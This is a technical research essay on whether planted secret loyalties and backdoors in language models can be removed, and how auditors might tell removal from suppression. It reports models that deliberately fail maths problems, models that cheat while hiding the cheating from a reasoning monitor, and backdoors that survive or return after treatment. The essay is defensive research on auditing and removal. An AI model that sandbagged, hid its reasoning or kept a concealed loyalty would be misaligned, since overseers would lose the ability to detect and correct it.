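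*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) lowered attack success by 38% to 60% by disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) in the most important layers. This seems to contradict Li and Kim's result, but the two experiments removed different things. Li and Kim returned attention to its state before the poisoning, when it could already pass the trigger along like any other word. *Backdoor Collapse* made the head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which also destroyed its original ability to pick out the trigger. Preventing attention from passing the trigger along can therefore weaken a backdoor even when the stored link between the trigger and the behaviour is intact.

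A similar remnant explains why a backdoor can return after a defender edits an adapter. The adapter is a product of two matrices, *BA*, in which *A* reads the input and *B* writes the output. If the defender erases a direction only from *B*, *A* still responds to the trigger, so the gradient for *B* along that direction is generally not zero and a little training can restore the direction. Even after Fu and Gao edited both matrices once with Li and Kim's formula, one pass through five poisoned examples restored the backdoor in more than 90% of tests.

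### Pruning

Pruning removes whole components, such as attention heads, or sets individual weights to zero. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes neurons that barely activate on clean inputs. If a model's backdoor shares components with ordinary abilities, pruning those components damages both.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tested five pruning strategies on language models with two kinds of backdoor. One kind made the model answer requests it would normally refuse, in about 21% of attempts. Removing half the attention heads lowered this rate to about 10%, and removing half the MLP layers lowered it to about 7%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their MMLU score. Pruning individual weights throughout the model lowered the rate to about 2% but left an MMLU score of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Because MMLU is a multiple-choice test, these scores may understate the damage to the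 models' written answers.

The other backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the model's replies, persisted under pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated. A loyalty that biases the model's judgements may be more like this backdoor than like one that switches off refusals.

The best pruning method also depends on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of removing attention heads, none of which requires knowing the trigger or having a clean model. Choosing heads by their gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but reinforcement learning and a method based on statistical uncertainty worked better when it was a writing style. A defender who does not know the kind of trigger therefore has no obvious way to choose a method.

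### Unlearning one association

Unlearning methods train a model to lose something specific. A simple version minimises

*E*(keep) − *λE*(forget)

where *E* is the model's error on each set of texts and *λ* sets how strongly to push it away from the unwanted ones. To remove a backdoor, the defender would fill the second set with triggered prompts and the attacker's intended replies, and so would have to know both.

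The choice of texts matters even more when removing a loyalty. A model that reviews software has to know who supplier *A* is, so training it to forget *A* would remove useful knowledge, and the model might still favour products it recognises as *A*'s by other signs. The defender wants to stop *A*'s interests from influencing the model's decisions, which requires examples of those decisions across many kinds of work.

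Even a good set of examples may only teach the model to hide what it was meant to unlearn. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to conceal the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the forgetting generalised well, it seemed to work much like a backdoor, presumably by detecting the subject and switching to a different response. If unlearning acts on a loyalty in the same way, the defender will have added a second hidden mechanism that suppresses the loyalty without removing it.

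## Test models whose hidden behaviour is too easy to erase

Most of the evidence on further training and editing comes from test models with planted behaviours. A remedy that works on one of these models may be a good one, or the planted behaviour may have been so shallow that almost any training would have stopped it. Several experiments in 2026 showed that planted behaviours are often that shallow.

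### Confessions from a model that had stopped

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced several test models that keep a secret. One of them receives an ordinary request with a "secret side constraint", an extra instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has learned to decode the instruction, follow it and never reveal it. For example, it might write a computer program that a user requested, explain it in Polish as the hidden instruction requires, and deny that there was a hidden instruction if the user asks.

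In 2026 researchers rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and tried to make it honest. They tested it on 400 new prompts, 176 of which contained a hidden instruction. The model carried out the instruction 81.25% of the time and admitted to it 0.56% of the time, or in about one conversation.

They then used self-report fine-tuning, a method Li and colleagues proposed in 2025. In half of the training examples, the assistant answers a factual question wrongly and then admits the error when asked. In the other half, it answers correctly and stands by its answer. The examples contain no hidden instructions, so the method relies on a model that learns to admit mistakes also becoming honest about its secrets.

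Confessions rose to 58.52% (103 conversations), but the model now carried out the hidden instructions in only 7.95% (14 conversations), so at least 89 of the confessions were false. A second method, generic honesty training, produced even more confessions and a similar loss of the hidden behaviour.

| Further training | Carried out the hidden instruction | Confessed when there was one | Confessed when there was none |
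| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.25% | 0.56% | Not reported |
| Self-report fine-tuning | 7.95% | 58.52% | 27.68% |
| Generic honesty training | About 13% | About 90% | 51.79% |

The wording of the confessions suggests that the model was repeating admissions of error from its training examples rather than describing a hidden instruction. In one conversation, the user asked the model to expand the sentence "It changed my life", and the hidden instruction told it to answer in Russian. The model replied in English, "That was a lie." When asked whether it had a side objective, it said that its last answer had not been the truth.

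Training the original test model on 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers, cut the execution rate from about 82% to about 8%, so honesty was not what stopped the behaviour either. The rate did not recover over the next 3,500 examples. The researchers describe the behaviour as erased, but a low execution rate could also mean that it was only suppressed.

These results cast doubt on a 2025 evaluation of honesty training by Wang and colleagues, which used side-constraint models but didn't report how often the models still followed the hidden instructions after training. Without that figure, readers can't tell from the confession rates alone how many of the confessions were true.

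### Simpler secrets and planted beliefs

Perhaps the model had only forgotten how to decode Base64. To check this, the researchers used a simpler test model that had learned never to say "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

Readers of the study asked whether a behaviour would last longer if the model had learned it from documents describing it, as some of the AuditBench models did. One of the researchers tested this with a model that flattered its users. It flattered them in 22 of 25 conversations before self-report fine-tuning and in none afterwards. The fine-tuned model also made four false confessions. Ordinary Alpaca training had a very similar effect. After self-report fine-tuning, the model said the Berlin Wall fell in 1985, so the training may have damaged more than the flattery.

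A planted false belief lasted somewhat better. A model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics expressed the belief in 77% of tests before Alpaca training and 29% after. This model was built on Qwen instead of Llama, so the difference may have little to do with the kind of secret.

One reader attributed the losses to ordinary forgetting. The planted knowledge was new and did not help the model with its next training task, so nothing preserved it. The reader expected changes to existing knowledge to last longer, which the Ed Sheeran result weakly supports. Since a capable model already knows a lot about any likely principal, a loyalty might also be harder to erase than a code or a forbidden word.

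Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that test models may not survive fine-tuning.

### Fifteen backdoors

Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, published a wider comparison in May 2026. It gave Llama models with 8 billion weights 15 backdoors, such as mentioning cats, answering in Spanish or insulting the user whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then applied untargeted training, usually the pirate training that had stopped most of the sleeper agents in the earlier replication. At each stage, they measured how often the backdoor still worked and how much of its mathematics test score the model had kept.

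The results depended heavily on how the backdoor had got into the model:

- **Prompted models** follow a system prompt that describes the trigger and the behaviour. Pirate training stopped the behaviour without lowering the mathematics score, probably because the models learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. When the researchers added the prompt only during testing, the behaviour mostly survived pirate training. It disappeared when they asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions.
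- **Adapter-trained models** resisted better than prompted models but were still fragile.
- **Fully fine-tuned models** were the sturdiest. In the sturdier models, pirate training cut the behaviour by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that full fine-tuning can spread its changes over many more directions than an adapter can. This may make the changes harder for later training to overwrite, though neither source tested that explanation directly.

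These are averages, and some backdoors survived even in adapters while others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. The researchers found no clear difference in durability between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed and open-ended behaviours. Neither longer training nor a larger model reliably made the backdoors more durable. Readers of a removal study therefore need a measurement of how durable the backdoors in its test models were, because a description of the models isn't enough to tell.

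Some studies "password-lock" a test model, so that it behaves well only when the prompt contains a password. This lets researchers show that the model still has an ability it appears to lack. But it also makes the good behaviour easier to restore, as researchers found with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that deliberately failed olympiad mathematics problems. They think training with the password keeps the good behaviour accessible. Results from password-locked models may therefore exaggerate how well a remedy would work on other models.

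The researchers also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They trained a Llama model on the questions and answers of the MMLU test, then gave it pirate training, and it retained most of the answers. Recent learning is therefore not always easy to erase, though they caution that a complex behaviour may be easier to lose than a memorised answer.

### How to read a removal study

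If any training at all would have stopped the behaviour, a remedy deserves credit only for what it adds. The useful figure is

gain = (behaviour left after untargeted training) − (behaviour left after the remedy)

with both treatments costing the model the same amount of capability. Suppose a study reports these invented results:

| Test model | Before treatment | After pirate training | After the new remedy | Gain |
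| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter-trained | 90% | 6% | 3% | 3 points |
| Fully fine-tuned | 90% | 68% | 35% | 33 points |

The remedy cut the behaviour from 90% to 3% in one model and from 90% to 35% in another. The smaller cut is much better evidence that the remedy works, because pirate training had little effect on the second model.

This comparison is fair only if the untargeted training is done well. Pirate training worked significantly better on the 15 backdoors than training on ordinary answers, so a study that tried only ordinary answers could overstate how well its own remedy works. The learning rate also matters. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights mentioned elephants or cats depending on a number in the prompt. When the researchers then trained it at a high learning rate only on prompts that called for elephants, it began to mention elephants even when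 the prompt called for cats. In experiments like this one, training at a tenth of the rate sometimes did not produce the same change, even with sixty times as many steps. The researchers recommend trying rates about ten times higher than usual.

High rates can damage a model, so a study must also report how much each treatment reduced capability. As a crude baseline, suppose a developer replaces a random fraction *q* of the model's replies with nonsense. The behaviour rate and the test score both fall to 1 − *q* times their former values, so anyone can cut a behaviour by 10% by lowering the score by 10%. Pirate training's 25% cut in the sturdier models is only slightly better than this baseline.

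Some of the damage may be superficial. In the 235-billion-weight model, about 40 good examples of the affected task often restored most of the lost performance and brought back only a little of the unwanted behaviour. A fair comparison would give every treated model a short repair like this, then measure capability and the unwanted behaviour again.

A study of a method meant to make a model confess should record, for each conversation, both whether the model carried out the behaviour and whether it admitted to it. Confession is informative only if the model confesses more often when it has carried out the behaviour than when it hasn't. After generic honesty training, the side-constraint model confessed in more than half of the conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

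The behaviour must also have appeared on the test prompts before treatment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* includes a model with secret knowledge of the user's gender, which is supposed to influence its answers. Researchers later tested this model on WildChat, a widely used collection of real conversations, and saw no sign of the influence, although nobody had trained the model further. A treatment tested only on those conversations would have seemed to work perfectly even if it had no effect.

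It helps to know how the original model behaved before anyone planted a hidden behaviour in it. In He and colleagues' experiments, planted hints already led the original 20-billion-weight model to abandon 26.1% of its correct answers. Their remedy, PEARL, lowered the test model's rate to 2.0%, so it went beyond undoing the planting and made the model better at resisting hints in general.

Finally, one kind of test model is not enough, because the choice of model can change which removal method looks best. He and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning cut the cheating to 6.6% in the 20-billion-weight model but left it at 74.8% in the 4-billion-weight model, slightly above where it had started. PEARL did well on both. But when they retrained the smaller model on a large number of cheating examples, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL.

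### Would a real loyalty be sturdier?

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that published attacks don't represent real ones well, because they mostly use cheap supervised fine-tuning and a model attacked so naively would be unlikely to reach production. This fits Banerjee's point that a loyalty planted early has to survive the rest of training. Attackers can also adapt. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), simple safety retraining often removed early backdoors, and later work tried to make them last.

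Even behaviours planted with adapters do not always vanish, so the side-constraint result is not a general law about adapters. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used backdoor methods to install useful behaviours that respond to a trigger. These behaviours often survived further training on ordinary instruction data, but some weakened when the new data was computer code.

There is also evidence that behaviour trained into models by commercial developers can be fragile. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whose censorship came from companies rather than safety researchers. In the discussion of the side-constraint study, a researcher who had worked with Chinese models said that the censorship in most of them was similarly brittle, and that training on Alpaca data removed it about as well as honesty training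 did. Censorship resembles a loyalty more than a forbidden word does, because it can serve a state's interests in many conversations. But its developers had little reason to make it survive retraining by outsiders, while someone planting a secret loyalty might have one.

An attacker may also not need a loyalty that survives much further training. An insider who acts just before release avoids most of the company's training, and a loyalty planted that late could be as easy to erase as those in the test models. Someone who acts earlier usually can't know exactly what training will follow. If complex behaviours are easier to lose, a broad loyalty might be harder to preserve than a fixed phrase.

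*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing test models, including those in AuditBench, also have damage unrelated to their hidden behaviour, which makes them less like anything a company would release. In He and colleagues' experiments, planting the cheating lowered the 20-billion-weight model's score on questions without hints from 57.5% to 45.5%. Some of what looks like removal in such a model may be recovery from the damage. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that the training method also strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can reveal a hidden behaviour, so the problem extends to detection.

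*Three types of model organism* distinguishes "worst-case" test models, such as sleeper agents, which researchers make as difficult as possible, from "natural" ones, which show how a problem could arise in realistic training. A remedy's success on a worst-case model is strong evidence only if there is good reason to think that model is harder to treat than a real case. A model that loses its backdoor when trained to talk like a pirate does not meet that standard. Failure is more informative, because a remedy that can't remove even a shallow backdoor is unlikely to work on a loyalty that somebody designed to persist.

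Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests studying habits that are already deeply ingrained in a model and share the structure of scheming, instead of planted behaviours. Researchers would try to train these habits away. This would be a harder test of whether training can change an established disposition, but the habits would not involve a principal, so the results might not apply to loyalties.

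For now, the closest test models are Lamerton and Roger's, also made by supervised fine-tuning. Anyone who reports removing the loyalty from one of these models should first show that pirate training does not also remove it.

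## Testing whether a loyalty is gone or only dormant

If a treated model stops favouring its principal under the known condition, the loyalty may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but untriggered. An auditor can try to bring it back by changing the model's prompts or by training copies of the model further. The table lists five tests, roughly from least to most demanding. As before, τ is the largest loyalty effect the auditor will tolerate. The clean control is a model of the same family that never had the loyalty, and the developer should give it the same treatment where possible.

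| Test | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known condition and paraphrases of it | The effect is below τ for every kind of wording. | Some wording still brings out the loyalty. |
| New conditions and control principals | The model favours *A* over similar principals no more than the clean control does. | The model favours *A* in a way that the clean control does not. |
| Training that reverses the treatment's style | The effect stays below τ once the model writes as it did before treatment. | The effect rises as the old style comes back. |
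| Continued ordinary training | The effect is below τ at every check. | The effect rises at some check, even if it falls again later. |
| Relearning | The model learns the loyalty about as slowly as the clean control. | The model learns it much faster. |

If a model shows the loyalty in a test, and does so again when the test is repeated, that is strong evidence that the loyalty was not removed. A test in which the loyalty doesn't appear is evidence of removal only for the inputs and training that the auditor tried.

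### Changing the inputs

The auditor can start by rerunning the conversations that exposed the loyalty, to compare the treated model directly with the untreated one. But the developer may have used those conversations in the treatment, so most of the evidence has to come from new ones. These should vary both the wording and the way the triggering condition appears. For example, a user might state a view or reveal it in an attached document, in the first message or the tenth, in English or another language. The auditor should report results for each kind of variation separately, because an average over ten kinds can hide one that still triggers the loyalty.

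New conditions are situations that nobody has yet linked to the loyalty. If the treatment covered reviews of supplier *A*'s software, the auditor might test procurement advice, press statements and job references. Lamerton and Roger used eight other politicians as control principals in their main evaluation.

A small sample can make almost any difference statistically insignificant, so an insignificant difference is not a pass. The auditor should instead require the highest plausible effect to be below the limit:

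(*a* − *b*) + 1.645 × √[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))/*n*] ≤ τ

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the model acts for *A* and for *B* in *n* conversations each. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. Suppose the rates are 12% and 11% and τ is 3 points. With 500 conversations per name, the bound is 4.3 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 per name and the same rates, the bound is 2.7 points and the model passes.

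Errors by the judge can also make a model pass when it should fail. In the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples, the judge found loyal behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, but they think the true number was closer to 13. Extra false alarms in these control conversations make the loyalty effect look smaller than it is, in this case by up to six points.

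A model can pass every test of this kind and still have the behaviour stored in its weights. The best evidence comes from unlearning research. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model with 6 billion weights whose accuracy on a set of unwanted material fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning. Special prompts, jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions), examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision did not bring the material back, but further training of the weights restored accuracy to 78.2%.

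### Further training that might revive the loyalty

Training models to talk like pirates stopped their backdoors, but the backdoors returned when the models learned to talk normally again. Every treatment therefore needs a similar reversal test. The auditor trains a copy of the treated model on ordinary answers in its earlier style until its replies resemble the old ones, then measures the loyalty effect. If the developer treated the model by editing its weights, there may be no new style to reverse, so the auditor instead repairs any abilities the edit damaged and tests again.

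The auditor should also continue training the model on the kind of data the company plans to use in later updates. A backdoor can disappear and then return during a single run, so one test at the end is not enough. Checks after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps would cover early and late changes with a moderate amount of testing. If each check wrongly flags a clean model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, 20 checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore repeat any check that flags the model, using new conversations, and put the clean control through the same training and checks.

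Ordinary training revives some suppressed material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it draws on unwanted knowledge. They used biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Circuit breaking rapidly lost its effect when they trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

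But continued ordinary training can also miss what a more direct test finds, so it is a weak test of whether anything is left, even though it is a good test of what a routine update might do. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a memorised secret out of a small test model. After fifty steps of training on background text from the same field, the model still gave the secret a probability below 0.3%. Training it on the secret itself raised the probability above 90% within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model had been edited.

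### The relearning test

In a relearning test, the auditor trains the treated model on a few examples of the old behaviour and measures how quickly it returns. That speed is only informative when compared with how quickly a model that never had the behaviour learns it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* lists step counts for the edited models and the unedited one, but not for a model that had never seen the secret, which might also learn a very short secret quickly.

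In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) rightly compared treated image classifiers with ones that had never had the backdoor. They treated the backdoored classifiers with five leading methods, all of which reduced the attack's success rate to a very low level. They then retrained each model for five passes through 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The success rate rose back to about 82% and 85% on average in models treated with two of the best methods, but stayed low in models that had never had the backdoor.

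It also stayed low in models that the researchers had trained on correctly labeled examples containing the exact trigger. Targeted training can therefore make a model behave like a clean one in this test, at least for image classifiers and when the defender knows the exact trigger.

Relearning has exposed weak treatments in language models too. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested methods for removing knowledge learned in pretraining. Whenever a method had left the model's other abilities intact, relearning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that, in models that handle images and text, backdoors returned after as few as 50 poisoned examples following older treatments, and substantially more slowly following its own.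 It compared the treated models with an untreated model but not a clean one, so the backdoor may still have returned faster than a clean model would learn it.

For a loyalty, the auditor could run the test as follows:

1. Make copies of the treated model and the clean control.
2. Train both on the same examples of the model acting for *A*, in the same order.
3. At regular intervals, measure the loyalty effect in situations that the examples do not cover.
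4. Repeat at several learning rates and with different random choices. Lee and colleagues counted the strongest recovery at any rate, because a badly chosen rate can make a model look resistant.
5. Repeat everything with examples of the model acting for *B*, a principal it was never loyal to.
6. Destroy the copies, since some of them are now loyal.

Step 3 matters because, if a loyalty is dormant, training on a few examples should bring back more of it than the examples teach. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that models that had unlearned certain keywords produced them again after training on related text without those keywords. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on forgotten material about either biology or cybersecurity also restored knowledge of the other. Similarly, the treated model has probably kept a more general loyalty if a few examples of lenient software reviews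 also make it favour *A* in procurement, while the clean control learns only the lenient reviews.

Step 5 guards against mistaking damage to the model for successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes attempts to restore forgotten knowledge in 11 treated versions of a Llama model. Two versions that had kept their general behaviour regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, and a badly damaged model is slow to learn anything.

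Let *N* be the number of examples a model needs before its loyalty effect reaches some fixed level, such as half the original. The treated model's special advantage in learning loyalty to *A* is then

*S* = [*N*(clean, *A*)/*N*(treated, *A*)] ÷ [*N*(clean, *B*)/*N*(treated, *B*)]

The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Examples needed for *A* | Examples needed for *B* | *S* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
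| Clean control | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| First treated model | 100 | 1,900 | 19 |
| Second treated model | 1,900 | 2,100 | 1.1 |
| Third treated model | 6,000 | 6,200 | 1.0 |

The first treated model fails and the second passes. The third seems to pass, but it learns so slowly that the auditor should have the developer repair it and then test it again.

Even with a control, results can differ widely between tasks. *UNO* (2025) measured how often image generators produced a forgotten category after 50 training updates, using a generator retrained without that category as the comparison. Every treated generator produced the category less often than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more often on photographs of faces. Although each figure comes from a single run of 128 images, the reversal is a good reason to test more than one kind of example. Results also depend on the treatment.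 In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), three passes through data in which one example in a thousand was poisoned restored a backdoor to 76.3% success after one treatment but only 2.3% after another.

### What a model that never saw the data looks like

O'Brien and colleagues show how a model behaves when it has nothing to relearn. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times longer than the best models in which the same knowledge had been suppressed after training. Other researchers have usually undone such suppression within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not change the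 filtered models' knowledge.

A model that never had a loyalty may not strongly resist learning one, which would make a dormant loyalty harder to spot. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which only a small part of the training data contains, but not for propensities, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without learning precise facts. They tested variants of a model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

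A secret loyalty is a propensity, so a clean model that already knows who *A* is and what would help *A* may need little training to start acting on that knowledge. If the clean control becomes loyal after 150 examples and the treated model after 100, the relearning test can hardly distinguish them, whether or not the loyalty is dormant. The test should work better for narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to teach a model their narrow loyalty, so a treated model that recovered the whole pattern, including its exceptions, from a few hundred examples would clearly have kept something from the original training. The auditor should therefore train the clean control first and check that it learns slowly enough for a difference to show.

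### Why a silent probe is weak evidence

If a probe detected the loyalty before treatment but not afterwards, the treatment may have removed the loyalty or only changed how the model represents it. If training moves the relevant information to a direction the probe does not measure, the probe's score falls even though the loyalty remains.

In *Beyond Forgetting*, the logit lens could not recover the forgotten knowledge from the altered activations after treatment, but training on a small number of relevant samples restored it completely. A positive probe result is more informative than a negative one. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe still detected the secret perfectly after the edit, and the secret came back almost at once. A positive result is a reason for further tests but not proof of a dormant loyalty.

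The auditor can train a new probe on the treated model, but if the treatment has stopped the behaviour, the model no longer produces loyal replies to use as positive examples. They can instead use conversations that would have activated the loyalty before treatment, but the new probe may then learn only to recognise the subject or the kind of user. Training the same sort of probe on the clean control shows how much of the new probe's score comes from recognising these.

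A probe stops being independent evidence once a developer uses it in training. The training rewards any change that lowers the probe's score, whether that change removes the behaviour or only hides it from the probe.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout.

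If we treat the 26% as the growth in cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 is about 4.1), while mentioned cheating fell by only about 10%. Someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement, even though the model was getting worse.

Training against a detector can sometimes help. OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better aligned agents when the optimisation was light. A developer might reasonably train against a probe in this way to try to remove a loyalty, but would then need a different detector to check whether it was gone.

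If a developer uses a detector to choose between treatments, a model with a dormant loyalty can be selected because the detector missed it, even if the detector was kept out of the training reward. Suppose the detector misses 10% of dormant loyalties, and the developer tries 20 treatments that do not work. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one treated model passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The developer might then present that model as a success in good faith. An outside auditor should therefore keep some probes and test conversations that the developer never sees, and should know how many treated models the developer tried.

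### What a run of clean results rules out

If a behaviour has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it in none of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean results leave plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* is about 9.5% with 30 trials, 3.0% with 100 and 0.1% with 3,000. For large samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation. Lamerton and Roger report two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider. When their model behaved normally in all 100 conversations about other politicians, the interval for normal behaviour was 96.3% to 100%, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

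The 9.5% bound assumes 30 independent trials, but each of Lamerton and Roger's groups of 30 contained only ten different prompts. If a prompt that fails once nearly always fails again, the auditor has in effect run only ten independent trials, and the bound rises to 26%. For the same number of conversations, using many different prompts is better than repeating a few.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt that the auditor used. Lamerton and Roger detected nothing in 1,350 samples, which gives an upper bound of 0.22% if the samples are treated as independent trials. Yet the models were loyal in about 70% of the conversations that met the activation condition.

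A rare condition is hard to find by testing ordinary prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 meets it, and the model then acts on the loyalty 70% of the time. The chance per prompt is 0.00007, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires

*n* = ln 0.05/ln(1 − 0.00007) ≈ 43,000 prompts.

An auditor who ran about 43,000 random conversations would expect to see about three loyal replies. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the other replies, those three would be mixed in with roughly 430 false alarms. An auditor who knew the condition that triggers the loyalty would have a 97% chance of seeing it after only three conversations that met the condition. Trying to guess the condition is therefore usually more useful than running a larger random sample.

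Treatment may weaken a loyalty without removing it, so the auditor should plan for a much lower rate than the original 70%. If the model still acts on the loyalty in 5% of conversations that meet the condition, the auditor needs 59 such conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How far a clean audit should change the estimate

An auditor also has to ask how often the whole audit would catch a loyalty that was there. Let π be the probability that the model is loyal before the audit, and *s* the audit's sensitivity, the share of loyal models it would catch. If the audit never raises false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is loyal despite passing:

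*P* = π(1 − *s*)/[π(1 − *s*) + 1 − π]

| Probability before the audit | Sensitivity 10% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

Suppose there is a 5% probability that a model still has a secret loyalty before an audit. If the audit has 10% sensitivity and finds nothing, that probability barely falls, however many conversations the audit includes. If the audit has 90% sensitivity, finding nothing cuts the probability to about a tenth of what it was.

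The second row is more relevant after treatment. A starting probability of 5% might suit a model that nobody has particular reason to suspect. If investigators have confirmed a loyalty and a developer has tried to train it away, the chance that some of it remains is much higher, because so many treatments only suppress what they target. With a starting probability of 50%, which is illustrative rather than measured, a model that passes an audit with 90% sensitivity still has a 9% chance of being loyal.

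A second audit helps more if it uses a method that can fail for different reasons than if it repeats the first. If two audits each catch half of all loyal models and their misses are independent, together they catch three quarters. If both rely on the same mistaken guess about the activation condition, they miss the same models and together still catch half.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted models

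Measuring an audit's sensitivity requires trying it on models whose history is known. The auditing game provides the basic design. Anthropic already includes trials of this general kind in its safety assessments. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists "Model Organism Trials" under the claim that Anthropic's models lack consistent dangerous goals.

To measure sensitivity to dormant loyalties, an organiser needs four kinds of model:

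- **Loyal and untreated.** An audit that misses many of these has no hope of finding dormant loyalties.
- **Loyal and suppressed.** The organiser treats these until the behaviour stops, then confirms on a copy that it can return. They provide the estimate of sensitivity that matters most here.
- **Clean and untreated.** These show how often the audit raises false alarms.
- **Clean and treated.** Without these, an auditor could score well by noticing that somebody had treated a model.

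The organiser gives the models random labels and keeps the key. The auditors write down their methods and their threshold for a verdict in advance, and the organiser reveals the key only after every verdict is in. The models should have loyalties to several principals under different conditions, and no auditor should have used the same models to develop a method. Clean models are essential for testing confession-based methods, because honesty training can produce false confessions.

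Suppose the auditors find nine of ten suppressed loyalties. Their estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from roughly 60% to 98%. If the probability that a model has a suppressed loyalty was 5% before the audit, finding nothing lowers it to somewhere between 0.1% and 2.1%. If they had found 45 of 50, the sensitivity interval would narrow to between 79% and 96%. Small samples also leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. Zero false alarms in ten models without a loyalty is compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

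These intervals allow for chance but not for differences between the planted loyalties and a real one. Lamerton and Roger's results show that a difference in training can greatly affect detection. When Petri's auditor was given both the principal and the activation condition, it brought out the loyalty in 10 of 20 conversations (50%) with their main 7-billion-weight model, but in only 3 of 60 (5%) with the three versions trained on a smaller share of loyal examples. Those versions were still loyal in most of the conversations meant to activate them.

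An unknown loyalty could differ from the planted ones in many more ways. It may serve a principal the auditors never considered, its designer may have tested it against known audits, and the model may be much larger. The suppressed models are also an incomplete sample, because the organiser includes only those whose loyalty somebody revived. A model whose loyalty was harder to revive would be mistaken for a successful removal and left out of the test.

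An auditor can partly allow for this by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the audit catches 90% of loyalties like the planted ones and 10% of others, and the auditor thinks a real loyalty is equally likely to be of either kind. The overall sensitivity is then 50%, so a clean audit lowers a starting probability of 5% to 2.6%, rather than to the 0.5% that 90% sensitivity would give. The 10% and the even odds are judgements. More trials with the same kind of planted model would not test them, but trials with new kinds would, especially if the models were made by people who had no part in designing the audit.

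## Putting the evidence together and deciding what to do with the model

After treatment and testing, a developer may have thousands of clean conversations and a probe that detects nothing, but also a relearning test that suggests the loyalty remains. Someone has to weigh these results and decide what to do with the model. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power make such decisions using a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. A removal case is a safety case for the claim that a loyalty is gone.

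### The parts of a removal case

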